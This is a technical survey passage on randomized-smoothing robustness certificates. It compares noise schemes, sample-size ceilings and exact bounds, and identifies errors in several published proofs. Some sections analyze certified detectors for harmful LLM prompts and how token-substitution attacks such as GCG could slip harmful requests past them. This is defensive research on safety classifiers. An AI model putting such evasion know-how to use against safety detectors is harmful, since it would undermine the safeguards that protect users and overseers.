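The table shows two inputs with ten possible labels, 10,000 copies and α = 0.001. To certify one change in the 20-word example, the majority rule needs a lower bound above 0.7, and the runner-up rule needs a guaranteed lead above 0.4.

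| Votes for winner | Votes for runner-up | Lower bound on p, majority rule | Guaranteed lead, runner-up rule | Certified by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,500 | 1,500 | 0.635 | 0.468 | runner-up rule only |
| 7,150 | 2,850 | 0.7008 | 0.396 | majority rule only |

On the second input, every vote that did not go to the winner went to a single competitor, so the runner-up rule has no advantage to offset its stricter bounds.

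Dividing α by the number of labels accounts for the chance of error in every label's bound. Dividing by two may seem sufficient because the rule seems to compare only two labels, but *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) shows with a counterexample that this can fail when the same sample also determines which labels to compare. If ten labels each have probability 0.1, each has a small chance of an unusually high count, and the label with the highest lower bound is the one most likely to have had such a count.

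A separate selection batch fixes the winner in advance. Among the competitors, only the true runner-up's upper bound then has to hold, because the highest upper bound is at least as large. We can therefore compute the winner's bound at α/2 and each competitor's upper bound at α/2, as long as we use the highest of those upper bounds.

*Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) uses the selection batch to identify both the top label and the runner-up, then bounds the probabilities of only those two labels using 100,000 new copies. If the selection batch doesn't show a clear runner-up, the method falls back on the majority rule. The test that identifies the runner-up can also be wrong, so the total failure probability has to include that chance of error.

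### How sample size limits the certificate

Suppose the base classifier returns the same label on every possible text, so p is exactly 1. A sample can't prove this. If all N votes agree, the Clopper–Pearson equation reduces to pᴺ = α, and the bound is

α^(1/N)

For N = 1,000 and α = 0.001 this is about 0.9931. No sample of that size can support a higher value, however reliable the model is.

| Settings | Copies to pick the label | Copies to bound p | α | Highest possible bound |
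|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.99970 |
| Cohen and colleagues | 100 | 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.99993 |
| Chen and colleagues | none | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.9999954 |

How much this matters depends on the noise. With masking and a majority rule, the required p is rarely close to 1, so a few thousand copies are often enough. Levine and Feizi repeated their tests on digits and photographs with 100 and 100,000 copies at α = 0.001, and the median certificates did not change.

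Uniform substitution requires a much higher p. With the four-word vocabulary and a = 0.7, p must be at least 0.9886 to certify two changes, 0.9958 for three and 0.99914 for four. A unanimous vote of 1,000 copies therefore certifies at most two changes. Certifying three takes 1,640 unanimous copies, and certifying four takes about 8,050. When the required p is close to 1, the number of unanimous copies needed is roughly ln(1/α) divided by 1 minus the required p.

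With the 50,257-token vocabulary and each token kept with probability a = 0.75, a majority certificate for one change requires a lower bound on the top class's probability that is within about three in a million of 1. At α = 0.001, reaching that bound takes about 2.1 million noised copies that all receive the same vote.

The certifiable radius is also limited with Gaussian noise, to about 3.8σ for 100,000 copies and α = 0.001. In the graphs of Cohen and colleagues, certified accuracy declines gradually as the radius grows, then drops to zero at this limit.

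### Detectors with a very low threshold

Masking only 10% of a prompt leaves it easy to read but rules out a majority certificate. Chen and colleagues work around this with a very low detection threshold, τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, or 46 copies in a million.

Lowering the threshold τ reduces the required p only slightly. The masking certificate holds only if the lower bound on p, minus the loss 1 − m^r, is at least τ, so p must be at least 1 − m^r + τ.

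| Changed tokens | Least p, m = 0.1 | Least p, m = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900046 | 0.750046 |
| 2 | 0.990046 | 0.937546 |
| 3 | 0.999046 | 0.984421 |
| 4 | 0.999946 | 0.996140 |
| 7 | impossible | 0.999985 |

We can now find the largest certificate these settings allow. With a million copies and α = 0.01, the bound on p is at most 0.01^(1/1,000,000), which falls short of 1 by 4.6 × 10⁻⁶. The condition becomes

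m^r ≥ 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ + 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ = 5.06 × 10⁻⁵

For m = 0.1, the ceiling is four changes, because four give 10⁻⁴, which passes, and five give 10⁻⁵, which fails. For m = 0.25, the ceiling is seven, because seven changes give 6.1 × 10⁻⁵, which passes, and eight give 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which fails.

Chen and colleagues report averages very close to both ceilings. They lengthened 50 harmful prompts by repeating each one, so that the request survived the masking. The average certificate was 3.94 changes at m = 0.1 with three repetitions and 6.84 at m = 0.25 with five. The first average means that at least 47 of the 50 prompts reached the ceiling of four. Averages this close to the ceiling would be a poor way to compare detectors, because a better detector could hardly score higher.

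The base detector must be extremely consistent to reach the ceiling. It can miss at most 37 of the million noisy copies to certify four changes at m = 0.1, and at most six to certify seven changes at m = 0.25.

More copies would not raise either ceiling, since 10⁻⁵ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ are below τ even if p is known exactly. Using fewer copies does lower them:

| Copies | Ceiling at m = 0.1 | Ceiling at m = 0.25 |
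|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 7 |

The threshold has a stronger effect. At m = 0.1, the ceiling falls to three changes when τ is raised to 0.0001, to two at 0.001 and to one at 0.01. At τ = 0.1, certifying a single change would require proof that p is exactly 1. Chen and colleagues found that the average certificate at this noise level was zero at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, for both masking and uniform substitution.

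#### The risk of false alarms

The low threshold also applies to harmless prompts. Suppose the base detector flags "How do I kill a Python process" when only the last two words are masked. With m = 0.1, the noise masks exactly those words with probability 0.1² × 0.9⁵, or about 0.006. That is over 100 times the threshold, so this one masking pattern is enough to make the smoothed detector flag the prompt.

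Chen and colleagues chose τ with this danger in mind. They took a set of harmless prompts and ran the detector on 100,000 noisy copies of each. When it flagged none of a prompt's copies, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on that prompt's flag rate was 1 − 0.01^(1/100,000), or 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. They also instructed the detector to treat unclear requests as safe.

As they point out, this does not establish a false-alarm rate for harmless prompts in general. Each bound covers one prompt, and the same prompts were used to set the threshold. The bound on a general rate depends on how many fresh prompts one tests, and extra noisy copies of the same prompts are no substitute. If 80 new harmless prompts, drawn at random from real use, produced no false alarms, the 99% upper bound on the rate would still be 5.6%.

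A low threshold also requires a deployed detector to draw many copies of each prompt. After four changes at m = 0.1, the guaranteed share of flagged copies may be little more than τ, and even at p = 1 it is only one in 10,000. A detector that draws 1,000 copies would then flag none of them about 90% of the time and let the harmful prompt through, even though the certificate still holds for the ideal smoothed detector. To have a 99% chance of flagging at least one copy when the share is exactly τ, the detector needs about 100,000 copies of every prompt it receives.

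## What the certificates achieve in tests and where they are loose

In early tests on images, Levine and Feizi compared their masking certificates with those Lee and colleagues had obtained from uniform random replacement. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the median certificate covered 8 changed pixels with masking and 4 with replacement. On ImageNet photographs, it covered 16 with masking and 1 with replacement.

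The ImageNet figures use different units. The 1 for replacement means one colour value, while the 16 for masking means 16 whole pixels, each with three colour values. The masking certificate therefore covers 16 changed colour values even if the attacker changes only one per pixel.

The median is also unstable when a classifier gets nearly half the images wrong, because each wrong answer ranks below every certificate. Levine and Feizi's ImageNet results, from a sample of 400 photographs with 50,176 pixels each, show how much this matters.

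| Pixels shown | Correctly labelled | Median certificate, all images | Median certificate, correctly labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52.75% | 0 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 61.00% | 16 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 62.50% | 11 | 16 |

Showing 500 pixels gives by far the largest certificates to the images that the classifier gets right, but the overall median is zero.

### Why masked copies are easier to classify

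Levine and Feizi attribute their method's advantage to how much of the image the base classifier can recover. In the photograph comparison described earlier, a masked copy carries 116,168 bits of information about the original, while a randomly replaced copy carries about 50,590, although masking and random replacement need the same p to certify one change.

The calculation treats all images as equally likely. Each colour value then has 256 equally likely settings and carries 8 bits. Masking shows 14,521 values and marks the rest as missing, so the copy carries 14,521 × 8 bits. Under replacement, the information per value is

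8 − H(a) − (1 − a) log₂ 255

where H(a) is the entropy of the keep-or-replace decision, the number of bits needed to tell someone which of the two happened. With a = 0.1, this is 8 − 0.469 − 7.195, or about 0.336 bits, compared with 0.772 for masking. The 0.469 bits are the price of not knowing whether a value is genuine, and without that term replacement would do as well as masking.

One of their experiments supports this account. They filled hidden pixels with the average shade of the training images instead of using a special symbol. On MNIST, accuracy fell only from 96.72% to 96.27% and the median certificate from 8 pixels to 7. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the median stayed at 7. Few real pixels have the same grey as the average shade, so a network can still detect which pixels are missing.

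Masking does not always preserve more, however. The same calculation for black-and-white pixels, with four changes to certify and independent masking, can go either way:

| Chance that replacement keeps a pixel | Least p for four changes | Bits per pixel, replacement | Bits per pixel, masking with the same least p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.796 | 0.029 | 0.084 |
| 0.8 | 0.993 | 0.278 | 0.156 |

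When a pixel can take only two values, its replacement often matches what the attacker would have written, which makes the replacement certificate much stronger. If the base classifier is reliable enough to reach p = 0.993, replacement can leave more of the image intact.

These results are consistent with the theorem of Chen and colleagues that replacement never certifies less than masking at the same keep rate and the same p (for a ≥ 1/V), because the noise affects p, so p can differ between the two methods. A classifier built for replaced copies can reach the same p on masked ones by first filling the gaps with random words, as in the theorem's proof, and a classifier that uses the masks may reach a higher p.

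Masking raises the real classifier's p, but it also lowers p' for the hypothetical worst-case classifier. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the second effect is nearly zero, so even a small gain in p puts masking ahead.

### Detectors built from language models

Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of noise on safety detectors made by prompting a language model to label a request as safe or unsafe. Before the detector reads a noisy prompt, a diffusion language model (one that generates text by gradually removing noise) tries to repair it. The repair counts as part of the base classifier, so the certificate needs no change. The noise altered 10% of the tokens, and the 50 harmful requests came from a benchmark called AdvBench. With the very low threshold described earlier and a million copies of each prompt, the average certificates, in tokens, were:

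| Detector | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

With 50 prompts, a difference of 0.02 is one extra token on one prompt, so the two methods tie on Vicuna and GPT-4o. Only the Llama-3 difference, 14 tokens in total, is substantial. Across the other three detectors, the average lower bound on p was 0.951 with masking and 0.945 with replacement. Masking has the higher bound, as the information argument predicts, but the gap is far smaller than on photographs. A language model can often detect that a random word is out of place, which may be why it loses little when the replacements are unmarked.

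Longer inputs favoured masking more consistently. Chen and colleagues repeated each request up to five times and tried two noise levels with Llama-3. Masking had the larger average certificate in seven of the eight combinations. With two repetitions and 25% noise, it covered an average of 4.20 tokens, compared with 3.26 for replacement. In another test, they added padding to the end of the prompt and applied noise to everything after the first ten tokens. At 50% noise, masking covered 12.35 substitutions in the noisy region, compared with 11.47 for replacement.

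*CERT-ED* (2024) compares masking with deletion on five text-classification datasets. On four of them, deletion gave higher accuracy and its certificates covered more altered texts. The coverage measure favours deletion because certificates for edit distance include insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. This does not explain the higher accuracy, which suggests that the trained classifiers handled shortened text better than text full of masks. They did so even though masked text carries more information, since dropping the mask symbols gives the text with the same words deleted. On film reviews with 95% of the words masked, accuracy fell to 50%.

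The exception was AG News, whose articles average about 38 words. Masking did better there when the noise removed more than 90% of the words. *CERT-ED* attributes this to the positions that masking preserves, which matter more when only three or four words remain.

### Discrete and Gaussian certificates for the same model

The comparisons so far mix the effect of the certificate with that of the model, because each kind of noise has its own trained model and its own p. Lee and colleagues separated these effects in a test on MNIST digits with every pixel rounded to black or white. They trained one network on randomly flipped pixels and computed both a discrete and a Gaussian certificate for it. The discrete certificate covered 3.46 changed pixels on average, and the Gaussian one 1.80. For four changed pixels, the discrete certificate guaranteed a correct label on 52.4% of the test images,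 and the Gaussian one on 11.9%.

Both certificates apply to this network because random flips can arise from Gaussian noise. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a pixel of value 0 or 1, then rounding the result to the nearer of the two values, leaves the pixel unchanged with probability Φ(0.5/σ) and flips it otherwise. The network receives only the rounded image, so one can treat the rounding either as part of the noise or as the first step of the base classifier.

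The Gaussian certificate is based on the worst case among all classifiers that receive the unrounded values, while the discrete certificate is based only on the worst case among those that round first. Because the classifiers that round first are a subset, their worst case can be no worse, so the discrete certificate is always at least as large as the Gaussian one.

With σ = 1, the noise keeps each pixel with probability 0.691, and the least p for a majority is:

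| Changed pixels | Discrete certificate | Gaussian certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.777 | 0.841 |
| 2 | 0.883 | 0.921 |
| 3 | 0.895 | 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.937 | 0.977 |

At p = 0.9, the discrete certificate covers three changes and the Gaussian one only one.

A second network, trained on unrounded Gaussian noise, reached 2.38 pixels with the Gaussian certificate. So some of the original gap came from applying that certificate to a network that was not trained on unrounded values, but a gap of more than a pixel remained. On ImageNet, where each method used its own network and its best settings, discrete noise guaranteed 53.8% accuracy against one changed colour value, compared with 37.2% for Gaussian noise.

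### What is lost by knowing only p

Rounding shows that a certificate can improve when it rules out classifiers that the real classifier could not be. The exhaustive search by Lee and colleagues measures how much room for improvement remains. They could run it because a black-and-white image of a digit has only 784 versions with one changed pixel and 306,936 with two.

The two-pixel certificate failed on 22.6% of the images, but only 7.4% were misclassified or open to attack, so about two thirds of the failures were false alarms. For the one-pixel certificate, the share was about two fifths.

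For larger budgets, nobody can check every altered image, but an attack gives an upper bound on the true robustness. Levine and Feizi ran a black-box attack, which uses only the classifier's outputs, on 275 digits with ten random restarts each. The attack needed a median of 31 changed pixels, while the median certificate on the full test set was 8. The median true robustness for these digits is therefore at most 31, and a stronger attack might lower that bound.

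*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) shows how extreme the loss can be when noise is drawn uniformly from a ball around the input. If a classifier returns the same label everywhere, p is 1 and no attack can lower it. But the certificate guarantees only a probability equal to the fraction of the ball around x' that overlaps the ball around x. For a fixed attack distance and ball radius, this fraction shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. Masking has a milder form of the same defect, as in the earlier example where even p = 1 could not certify three changes.

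Trained networks also showed signs of this loss. If the certificate is exact at some image, the label's probability must fall when the ball of noise grows slightly. For nearly half of the CIFAR-10 images that the networks classified correctly, the probability rose, so the certificate for those images was lower than the true value.

#### Requiring votes of 0 or 1

Chen and colleagues restrict the minimization to 0/1 votes, so the worst classifier must include each noisy copy entirely or exclude it. This makes the minimization a 0/1 knapsack problem. The selected copies' total probability under x only has to be at least the estimated lower bound on p, because there may be no selection that adds up to it exactly.

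Their algorithm goes through the copies one at a time. It keeps a list of every total that some selection can reach under x, and the lowest total under x' for each. In the one-word example (V = 4, a = 0.7, b = 0.1), the list starts with 0. Adding "slow" makes 0.7 reachable, with a total of 0.1 under x'. After "dull" and "tense", the list also contains 0.8, with 0.2 under x', and 0.9, with 0.3 under x'. The only reachable total above 0.9 is 1, which takes all four words and has a total of 1 under x'. Of the totals that meet a lower bound of 0.85, 0.9 has the lowest total under x', which gives the guarantee of 0.3 found earlier.

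For text, the algorithm is too slow and gains almost nothing. The number of copies grows exponentially with the text's length, and the list of totals can too. The fractional solution needs to split at most one copy, and taking that copy whole gives a permitted 0/1 classifier. The improvement therefore cannot exceed the probability of one copy under x', which is at most 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, for a 20-word text with a = 0.7. Chen and colleagues used fractional votes for all their reported certificates.

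#### Measuring the classifier more than once

More measurements can rule out more of the imaginary classifiers. Ettedgui and colleagues propose probing the base classifier with several kinds of noise and minimizing only over classifiers that match every result. The deployed classifier still uses only the original noise, so its accuracy doesn't change. They prove that enough probes bring the certificate arbitrarily close to the true worst case, although the number their general proof requires grows exponentially with the dimension.

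Their theorems concern continuous noise, but the linear program for discrete noise can take extra constraints in the same way. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring the label's probability at several reference inputs and adding one equation for each. The resulting program is hard to solve. With one equation, sorting by likelihood ratio gives the answer, but with several there may be no sorting order that does.

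#### Computing the exact worst case for a decision tree

For a simple enough classifier, one can skip the imaginary classifiers. Lee and colleagues do this for decision trees over yes-or-no features, provided each feature appears at most once in the tree.

In a small example, a decision tree scores molecules by the substructures they contain. It first checks for substructure A. If A is present, it checks for B and returns 0.95 if B is present and 0.85 if not. If A is absent, it checks for C and returns 0.8 if C is present and 0.4 if not. The input molecule has all three substructures. The noise keeps each feature with probability 0.8 and flips it otherwise.

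The average score can be computed from the bottom of the tree up, without sampling. The B branch averages 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.93, and the C branch averages 0.72. The average over the whole tree is p = 0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.888.

An attacker who changes a feature swaps the weights 0.8 and 0.2 at the tree's only check of that feature. Changing B lowers its branch's score to 0.87, and changing C lowers its branch's score to 0.48. A change in one branch doesn't affect the other, so it is enough to record each branch's lowest score for each number of changes, then try every way of dividing the budget at the check above them.

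| Changed features | Worst choice | Exact lowest score | Bound from p alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.762 | 0.552 |
| 2 | A and C | 0.570 | 0.288 |

The score is still 0.558 when all three features are changed, so the tree is safe against any attack on its features. A certificate computed from p alone guarantees a majority against only one change.

Lee and colleagues ran the comparison on a dataset for predicting a biophysical property of molecules, each described by 1,024 yes-or-no features. On average, the exact lowest probability exceeded the bound from p alone by 0.358 for one change and 0.402 for two, which are large gaps for a probability. But the method requires each feature to appear only once in the tree. Changes cannot be handled branch by branch in a neural network, because it combines every word with every other.

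### When the noise hides the words that matter

Better knowledge of the classifier cannot help when p is low, and noise that hides the important words limits p for any classifier. Chen and colleagues define K as the smallest number of positions whose information one must remove before a harmful request is no longer recognizable as harmful. For example, a request for help hacking into a company network might have K = 2, with one position for the action and one for the target.

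Suppose the noise masks each position with probability m. It hides all K critical positions with probability m^K, and a detector that goes by the meaning then has no reason to flag the prompt. So p is at most 1 − m^K. Certifying r changes at threshold τ requires p to be at least 1 − m^r + τ. Combining the two gives

m^r ≥ m^K + τ

so r can be at most K − 1. That is also the most one could want from a detector that is always right, because an attacker who replaces all K critical words has made a different request. A detector that keeps flagging the prompt after its harmful content is gone could get a larger certificate, but only by being wrong.

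Chen and colleagues estimated K themselves for the 50 AdvBench requests, and K − 1 averaged 2.12. The GPT-4o certificates of 2.00 and 2.02 are therefore close to the limit, if one accepts these estimates, which nobody else checked. The picture changes when the requests are repeated, since K grows with each repetition. These averages are for Llama-3 with random replacement of 25% of the tokens:

| Copies of the request | Limit from meaning, K − 1 | Limit from noise and threshold | Certified |
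|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.10 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 5.24 | 4.54 | 3.26 |
| 3 | 8.36 | 6.16 | 5.34 |
| 5 | 14.60 | 7.96 | 6.62 |

Chen and colleagues' formula suggests that the threshold causes the growing distance between the first two limits. They attribute it instead to the noise, which they say is more likely to remove necessary information from a longer request. But repeating a request makes it less likely that the noise hides every critical word, because m^K shrinks as K grows. For masking with a threshold near zero, the noise limit would equal K − 1 however often the request appeared. With m = 0.25, though, m^r drops below their threshold after seven changes, so further repetition cannot raise the limit.

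The problem arises much sooner for majority certificates. At a noise level of m = 0.8, the condition becomes 0.8^r > 0.5 + 0.8^K. To be certified against r = 1 change, a text then needs at least K = 6 critical words, rising to 9 for two changes and 20 for three, even if the classifier is right whenever at least one of those words remains in the noisy input. A review whose verdict rests on a single phrase therefore gets no certificate, while a long review that repeats its opinion throughout may get one.

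Chen and colleagues suggest noise that depends on the text and leaves the important words unchanged. The certificate would then have to account for an attacker who changes which words the noise leaves alone, a problem they leave open.

### A certificate without noise

A classifier that needs no noise avoids this drawback. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) introduces one for images, called Box-NN. It stores labeled boxes, each of which specifies a range of values for every pixel. The classifier gives an image the label of the nearest box, measuring distance as the number of pixels that fall outside their ranges.

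The certificate relies on the fact that changing one pixel changes the distance to any box by at most one. Each pixel an attacker changes can therefore bring a competing box one step closer and push the nearest box one step away, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the nearest box is 20 pixels away and the nearest box with a different label is 47 away, the gap is 27, so changing 13 or fewer pixels cannot alter the label. The guarantee has no sampling error because it doesn't use a vote or an estimate of p.

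On MNIST, Box-NN's median certificate was 13 pixels, compared with 8 for Levine and Feizi's masking and 10 for the tighter analysis of masking by Jia and colleagues. The closest competitor, at 12, was a method by Hammoudeh and Lowd that also avoids sampling. It divides the pixels into fixed groups and takes a vote among the groups, so each changed pixel can affect only one vote. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format, Box-NN reached 22 pixels and masking reached 16.

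Pal and colleagues motivate the boxes with a theorem about the data. If some classifier errs with probability at most δ when an attacker may change r of n pixels, then at least one class has all but δ of its probability inside a region containing at most a fraction C e^(−r²/n) of all possible images, where C depends on the classifier and is at least 1. At the robustness Box-NN achieves, 13 changes to a 784-pixel digit, the exponential is 0.81, so the theorem barely constrains the data. It becomes informative only for much larger budgets, such as 100 pixels, where the exponential is about 0.000003.

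Box-NN gives up some accuracy in return. Against attacks on only a few pixels, masking with well-chosen settings guarantees a correct label on more images than Box-NN does. Boxes are also hard to train, because moving the edge of a range usually changes no distance and so gives no indication of which way to adjust it. Pal and colleagues replace the pixel count with a smoother measure during training and start from boxes drawn around randomly chosen training images. This worked on images of digits and clothing, but they report that learning good boxes becomes harder on more complicated data.

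## Checking a derivation for errors

A program with a wrong formula prints certificates just as readily as one with the right formula, and attacks seldom expose the difference. Real models are usually much more robust than the worst classifier, so a false certificate may never meet an input that breaks it. It is better to test a derivation on cases where the answer is known in advance. Five tests catch most mistakes:

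1. The class masses sum to one under x and, separately, under x'.
2. With r = 0, the bound on p' equals p.
3. If the noise leaves the whole input visible, no budget above zero is certified.
4. For three words and V = 3, the bound agrees with a linear-program solver.
5. A planted worst-case classifier attains the bound but never falls below it.

The first test, that the masses sum to 1, catches counting errors. Where x and x' differ, uniform substitution can produce V − 2 words that match neither input. If we write V − 1 by mistake, the masses for one changed word with V = 4, a = 0.7 and b = 0.1 add up to 1.1. The sum under x' needs a separate check because some errors, such as treating lists of 10 and 20 words as equal in size, give a correct total under x but a wrong one under x'.

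For the fourth test, take uniform substitution with a = 0.6 and b = 0.2. There are only 27 possible noisy copies, so we can find each one's probability by multiplying three numbers, without using the class formula. The solver then has 27 unknown votes and one equation. At p = 0.9 it should return these values:

| Changed words | Class masses under x, highest ratio first | Lowest p' |
|---|---|---|
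| 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.36, 0.24, 0.28, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.216, 0.216, 0.288, 0.152, 0.096, 0.024, 0.008 | 0.364 |

Running all 26 altered inputs takes little time and also tests the claim that inputs at the same distance share a curve. The test needs at least one value of p inside each class, because a wrong ratio in the last class affects only the last piece of the curve. A solver has limited precision, so checking the direction of rounding requires exact fractions.

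The planted classifier uses the greedy votes. The certificate is false if this classifier's p' is below the bound, and may be valid but looser than necessary if p' is above it.

Running the full program with the same classifier in place of the model also tests the sampling and the stored thresholds. With four of 20 words visible, certifying two changes requires p above 0.8684. A planted classifier with p = 0.868 has p' just below one half, so at α = 0.001 the program should certify it for two changes in at most one run in 1,000 on average. Many thousands of runs are practical because no neural network is involved.

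### A condition that is too weak by one

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* applies ablation to chatbot prompts and writes ρ for the overlap probability. Its theorem certifies a label with probability p_A against a runner-up with probability p_B if

p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ

The main text and the algorithm repeat this condition. But the last line of the proof reads

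p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ)

which is the condition that Levine and Feizi proved. The right-hand sides differ by exactly 1.

With two labels, p_B = 1 − p_A, so the printed condition reduces to p_A − (1 − ρ) > 0. This guarantees only that label A still has nonzero probability after the attack. To guarantee a majority, p_A − (1 − ρ) must exceed 1/2.

With n = 20, k = 14 and one changed word, ρ = 6/20 = 0.3. A classifier built to return "harmful" unless it sees the attacker's word has p = 1 on the clean prompt and p' = 0.3 on the altered prompt, so the label changes. The printed condition still certifies the clean prompt, because the lead of 1 exceeds 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The correct condition requires a lead above 1.4, which is impossible. The paper describes a classifier of this kind to argue that its bound is tight, but does not work through a numerical example.

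The r = 0 test also exposes the mistake. With no changes, ρ is 1, so the required lead is −1 and even a label losing the vote would qualify. The full-visibility test does not expose it, because there ρ is 0 and the required lead is 1, which no label can exceed. The paper presents this as confirmation of the theory.

The reported radii are too large to have come from the correct condition, so the error is more than a misprint and affects the experimental results. At 70% retention, the noise leaves more than half the tokens visible, so the correct condition cannot certify robustness to even one changed token. The paper reports average radii of 14.3 to 15.2 tokens at this setting, and a median of 8 in another table.

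The printed condition cannot produce these figures either. With the stated 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, the lower bound on p_A is at most 0.999931, so ρ must exceed 0.000069. At 70% retention ρ is at most 0.3^r, which is 0.00022 for seven changes and 0.000066 for eight. No prompt can therefore get a radius above seven. The same calculation for other settings gives:

| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Ceiling, printed condition | Ceiling, correct condition |
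|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 90 | 6 |
| 30% | 21 | 26 | 1 |
| 50% | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| 70% | 8 | 7 | 0 |

These ceilings apply to long prompts, and those for short prompts are the same or lower, so neither version of the theorem supports the reported radii of 14 to 15. The paper's attack results do not depend on the formula. These include a 1.2% success rate at 70% retention for GCG, which optimizes the wording of an attack.

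### Multiplying the loss by β

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, tried to tighten the ablation bound for text. The standard proof subtracts Δ(r), the probability that at least one changed position is visible. They subtract βΔ(r) instead, where β is the probability that the base classifier returns the label on a noisy copy of x, given that at least one changed position is visible.

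The bound p' ≥ p − βΔ(r) is correct, since βΔ(r) is the term that the standard proof replaces with its upper bound Δ(r). But β depends on which positions the attacker changes, so a certificate must use the largest β over all possible choices of positions.

Zeng and colleagues instead estimate an average over random sets of r positions. For each set, their first algorithm draws random masks, discards those that hide the whole set, and records how often the classifier returns the label with the remaining masks. The average was very close to p on two datasets, so their certification algorithm skips this step and uses the observed share of votes as β.

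The average of β over the position sets equals p for every classifier, apart from sampling error. Each mask shows k positions, so each overlaps the same fraction Δ(r) of the sets. Averaging over all the sets therefore weights every mask equally, which gives the ordinary vote share. The agreement with p reveals nothing about the attacker's best choice, except that the largest β must be at least p, because a maximum cannot be below an average.

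For example, suppose a film review has 20 words and each randomized copy shows four of them. The classifier returns "positive" on every copy that shows "superb" and on about 56% of the others, so p = 0.65. If the attacker replaces "superb" with a word that always makes the classifier return "negative", p' falls to 0.45. β is 1 for the replaced position and averages 0.63 over the other 19, so its average over all 20 is 0.65. Using that average gives a bound of 0.65 − 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.52, which is above 0.5, so the method certifies a label that the attacker can change.

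Setting β to p generally makes the bound too high by (1 − p)Δ(r). The error is zero at r = 0, at p = 1, and when the certificate fails anyway under full visibility, so it shows up only in checks that use the solver or the planted classifier.

We can repair the idea with more measurements. For each position, we estimate an upper bound on the probability that the position is visible and the classifier returns the label. Subtracting the r largest of these bounds from the lower bound on p gives a valid certificate, provided that all the bounds hold simultaneously. For "superb" this probability is 0.2, which gives the correct bound of 0.45. If the classifier relied on all positions equally, the probability would be 0.13 at each, and the bound of 0.52 would be justified.

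#### A loop that stops one step late

The printed certification algorithm has another error. It raises r until the condition fails, then returns that r instead of the last one that passed. When every word is visible, it returns 1 for any correctly labelled text whose lower bound on p is above one half.

The published results fit this explanation. On short film-review sentences, Zeng and colleagues report a median certificate of one word when the noise masks only 20% of the text. No correct value of β can support that certificate, because the largest β is at least p, so the guaranteed p' is at most p(1 − Δ(1)), or about 0.2.

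If the experiments followed the printed algorithm, every certificate is one word too large. The headline medians would then drop from five words to four for news articles and from two to one for film reviews, and correcting for β could lower them further. For a 38-word article with four words visible, certifying four changes requires p above 0.872, but setting β to p allows any p above 0.796.

*MaskPure* uses the same approximation for β and lists a median of one word with only 10% of the text masked.

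#### Counting the masks twice

*RobustMask* bounds how much an attacker can raise a document's relevance score. Its proof multiplies βΔ(r) by 1/C(n, k), the probability of one particular mask. But Δ(r) is already a sum of mask probabilities, so the proof counts them twice.

A three-word document gives a counterexample to the theorem. Suppose the ranking model is shown one word at a time and gives a score of 1 if that word is a certain trigger and 0 otherwise. Writing the trigger into the document raises the average score from 0 to 1/3, but the theorem limits the rise to 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, even with β at its maximum of 1.

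When 23 words are visible in a 58-word passage, the average length in one of the test collections, the extra factor is about 10⁻¹⁶. Any measurable lead over the next document would then certify the ranking against changes to every word. The paper reports much smaller certificates, so its experiments probably used a different formula. The r = 0 and full-visibility tests can't detect the extra factor, because the loss is zero in the first and the factor equals 1 in the second.

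One line of the same proof also omits the leading "1 −" from Δ(r). Setting r = 0 exposes the error, because the loss would be 1 even though the input hasn't changed.

### Noise chosen by looking at the input

A certificate compares the noisy copies of x with those the deployed system would make from x'. If the system's noise depends on the input, an attacker who changes the words can also change the noise.

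Suppose the noise always shows the longest word and masks the rest, so "slow but brilliant" leaves only "brilliant" visible. If an attacker replaces "slow" with "catastrophic", the noise shows "catastrophic" and masks "brilliant", so editing a masked word can still change the visible text.

To avoid this mistake, a test program should run the noise procedure from scratch on x', without reusing the masks or probabilities chosen for x. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) raises the same concern about earlier methods that tune Gaussian noise to each input.

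*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives a counterexample in two dimensions. The base classifier returns class 1 within distance 1 of the origin and class 0 elsewhere. A method that picks σ to maximize the certified radius will choose a large σ at (50, 0). With σ = 20, for instance, the formula gives a radius of about 77, so the certified ball includes the origin. That certificate is correct if the origin also gets noise with σ = 20. But at the origin the method starts from σ = 0.25 and moves to a smaller value, so the smoothed classifier returns class 1 there.

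Even small differences in the noise level σ matter when the input has many coordinates, because σ can then be inferred from the overall size of the noise. For CIFAR-10 images and p = 0.99, the same paper finds that a certificate is possible only if the smaller of the two noise levels is more than 96% of the larger.

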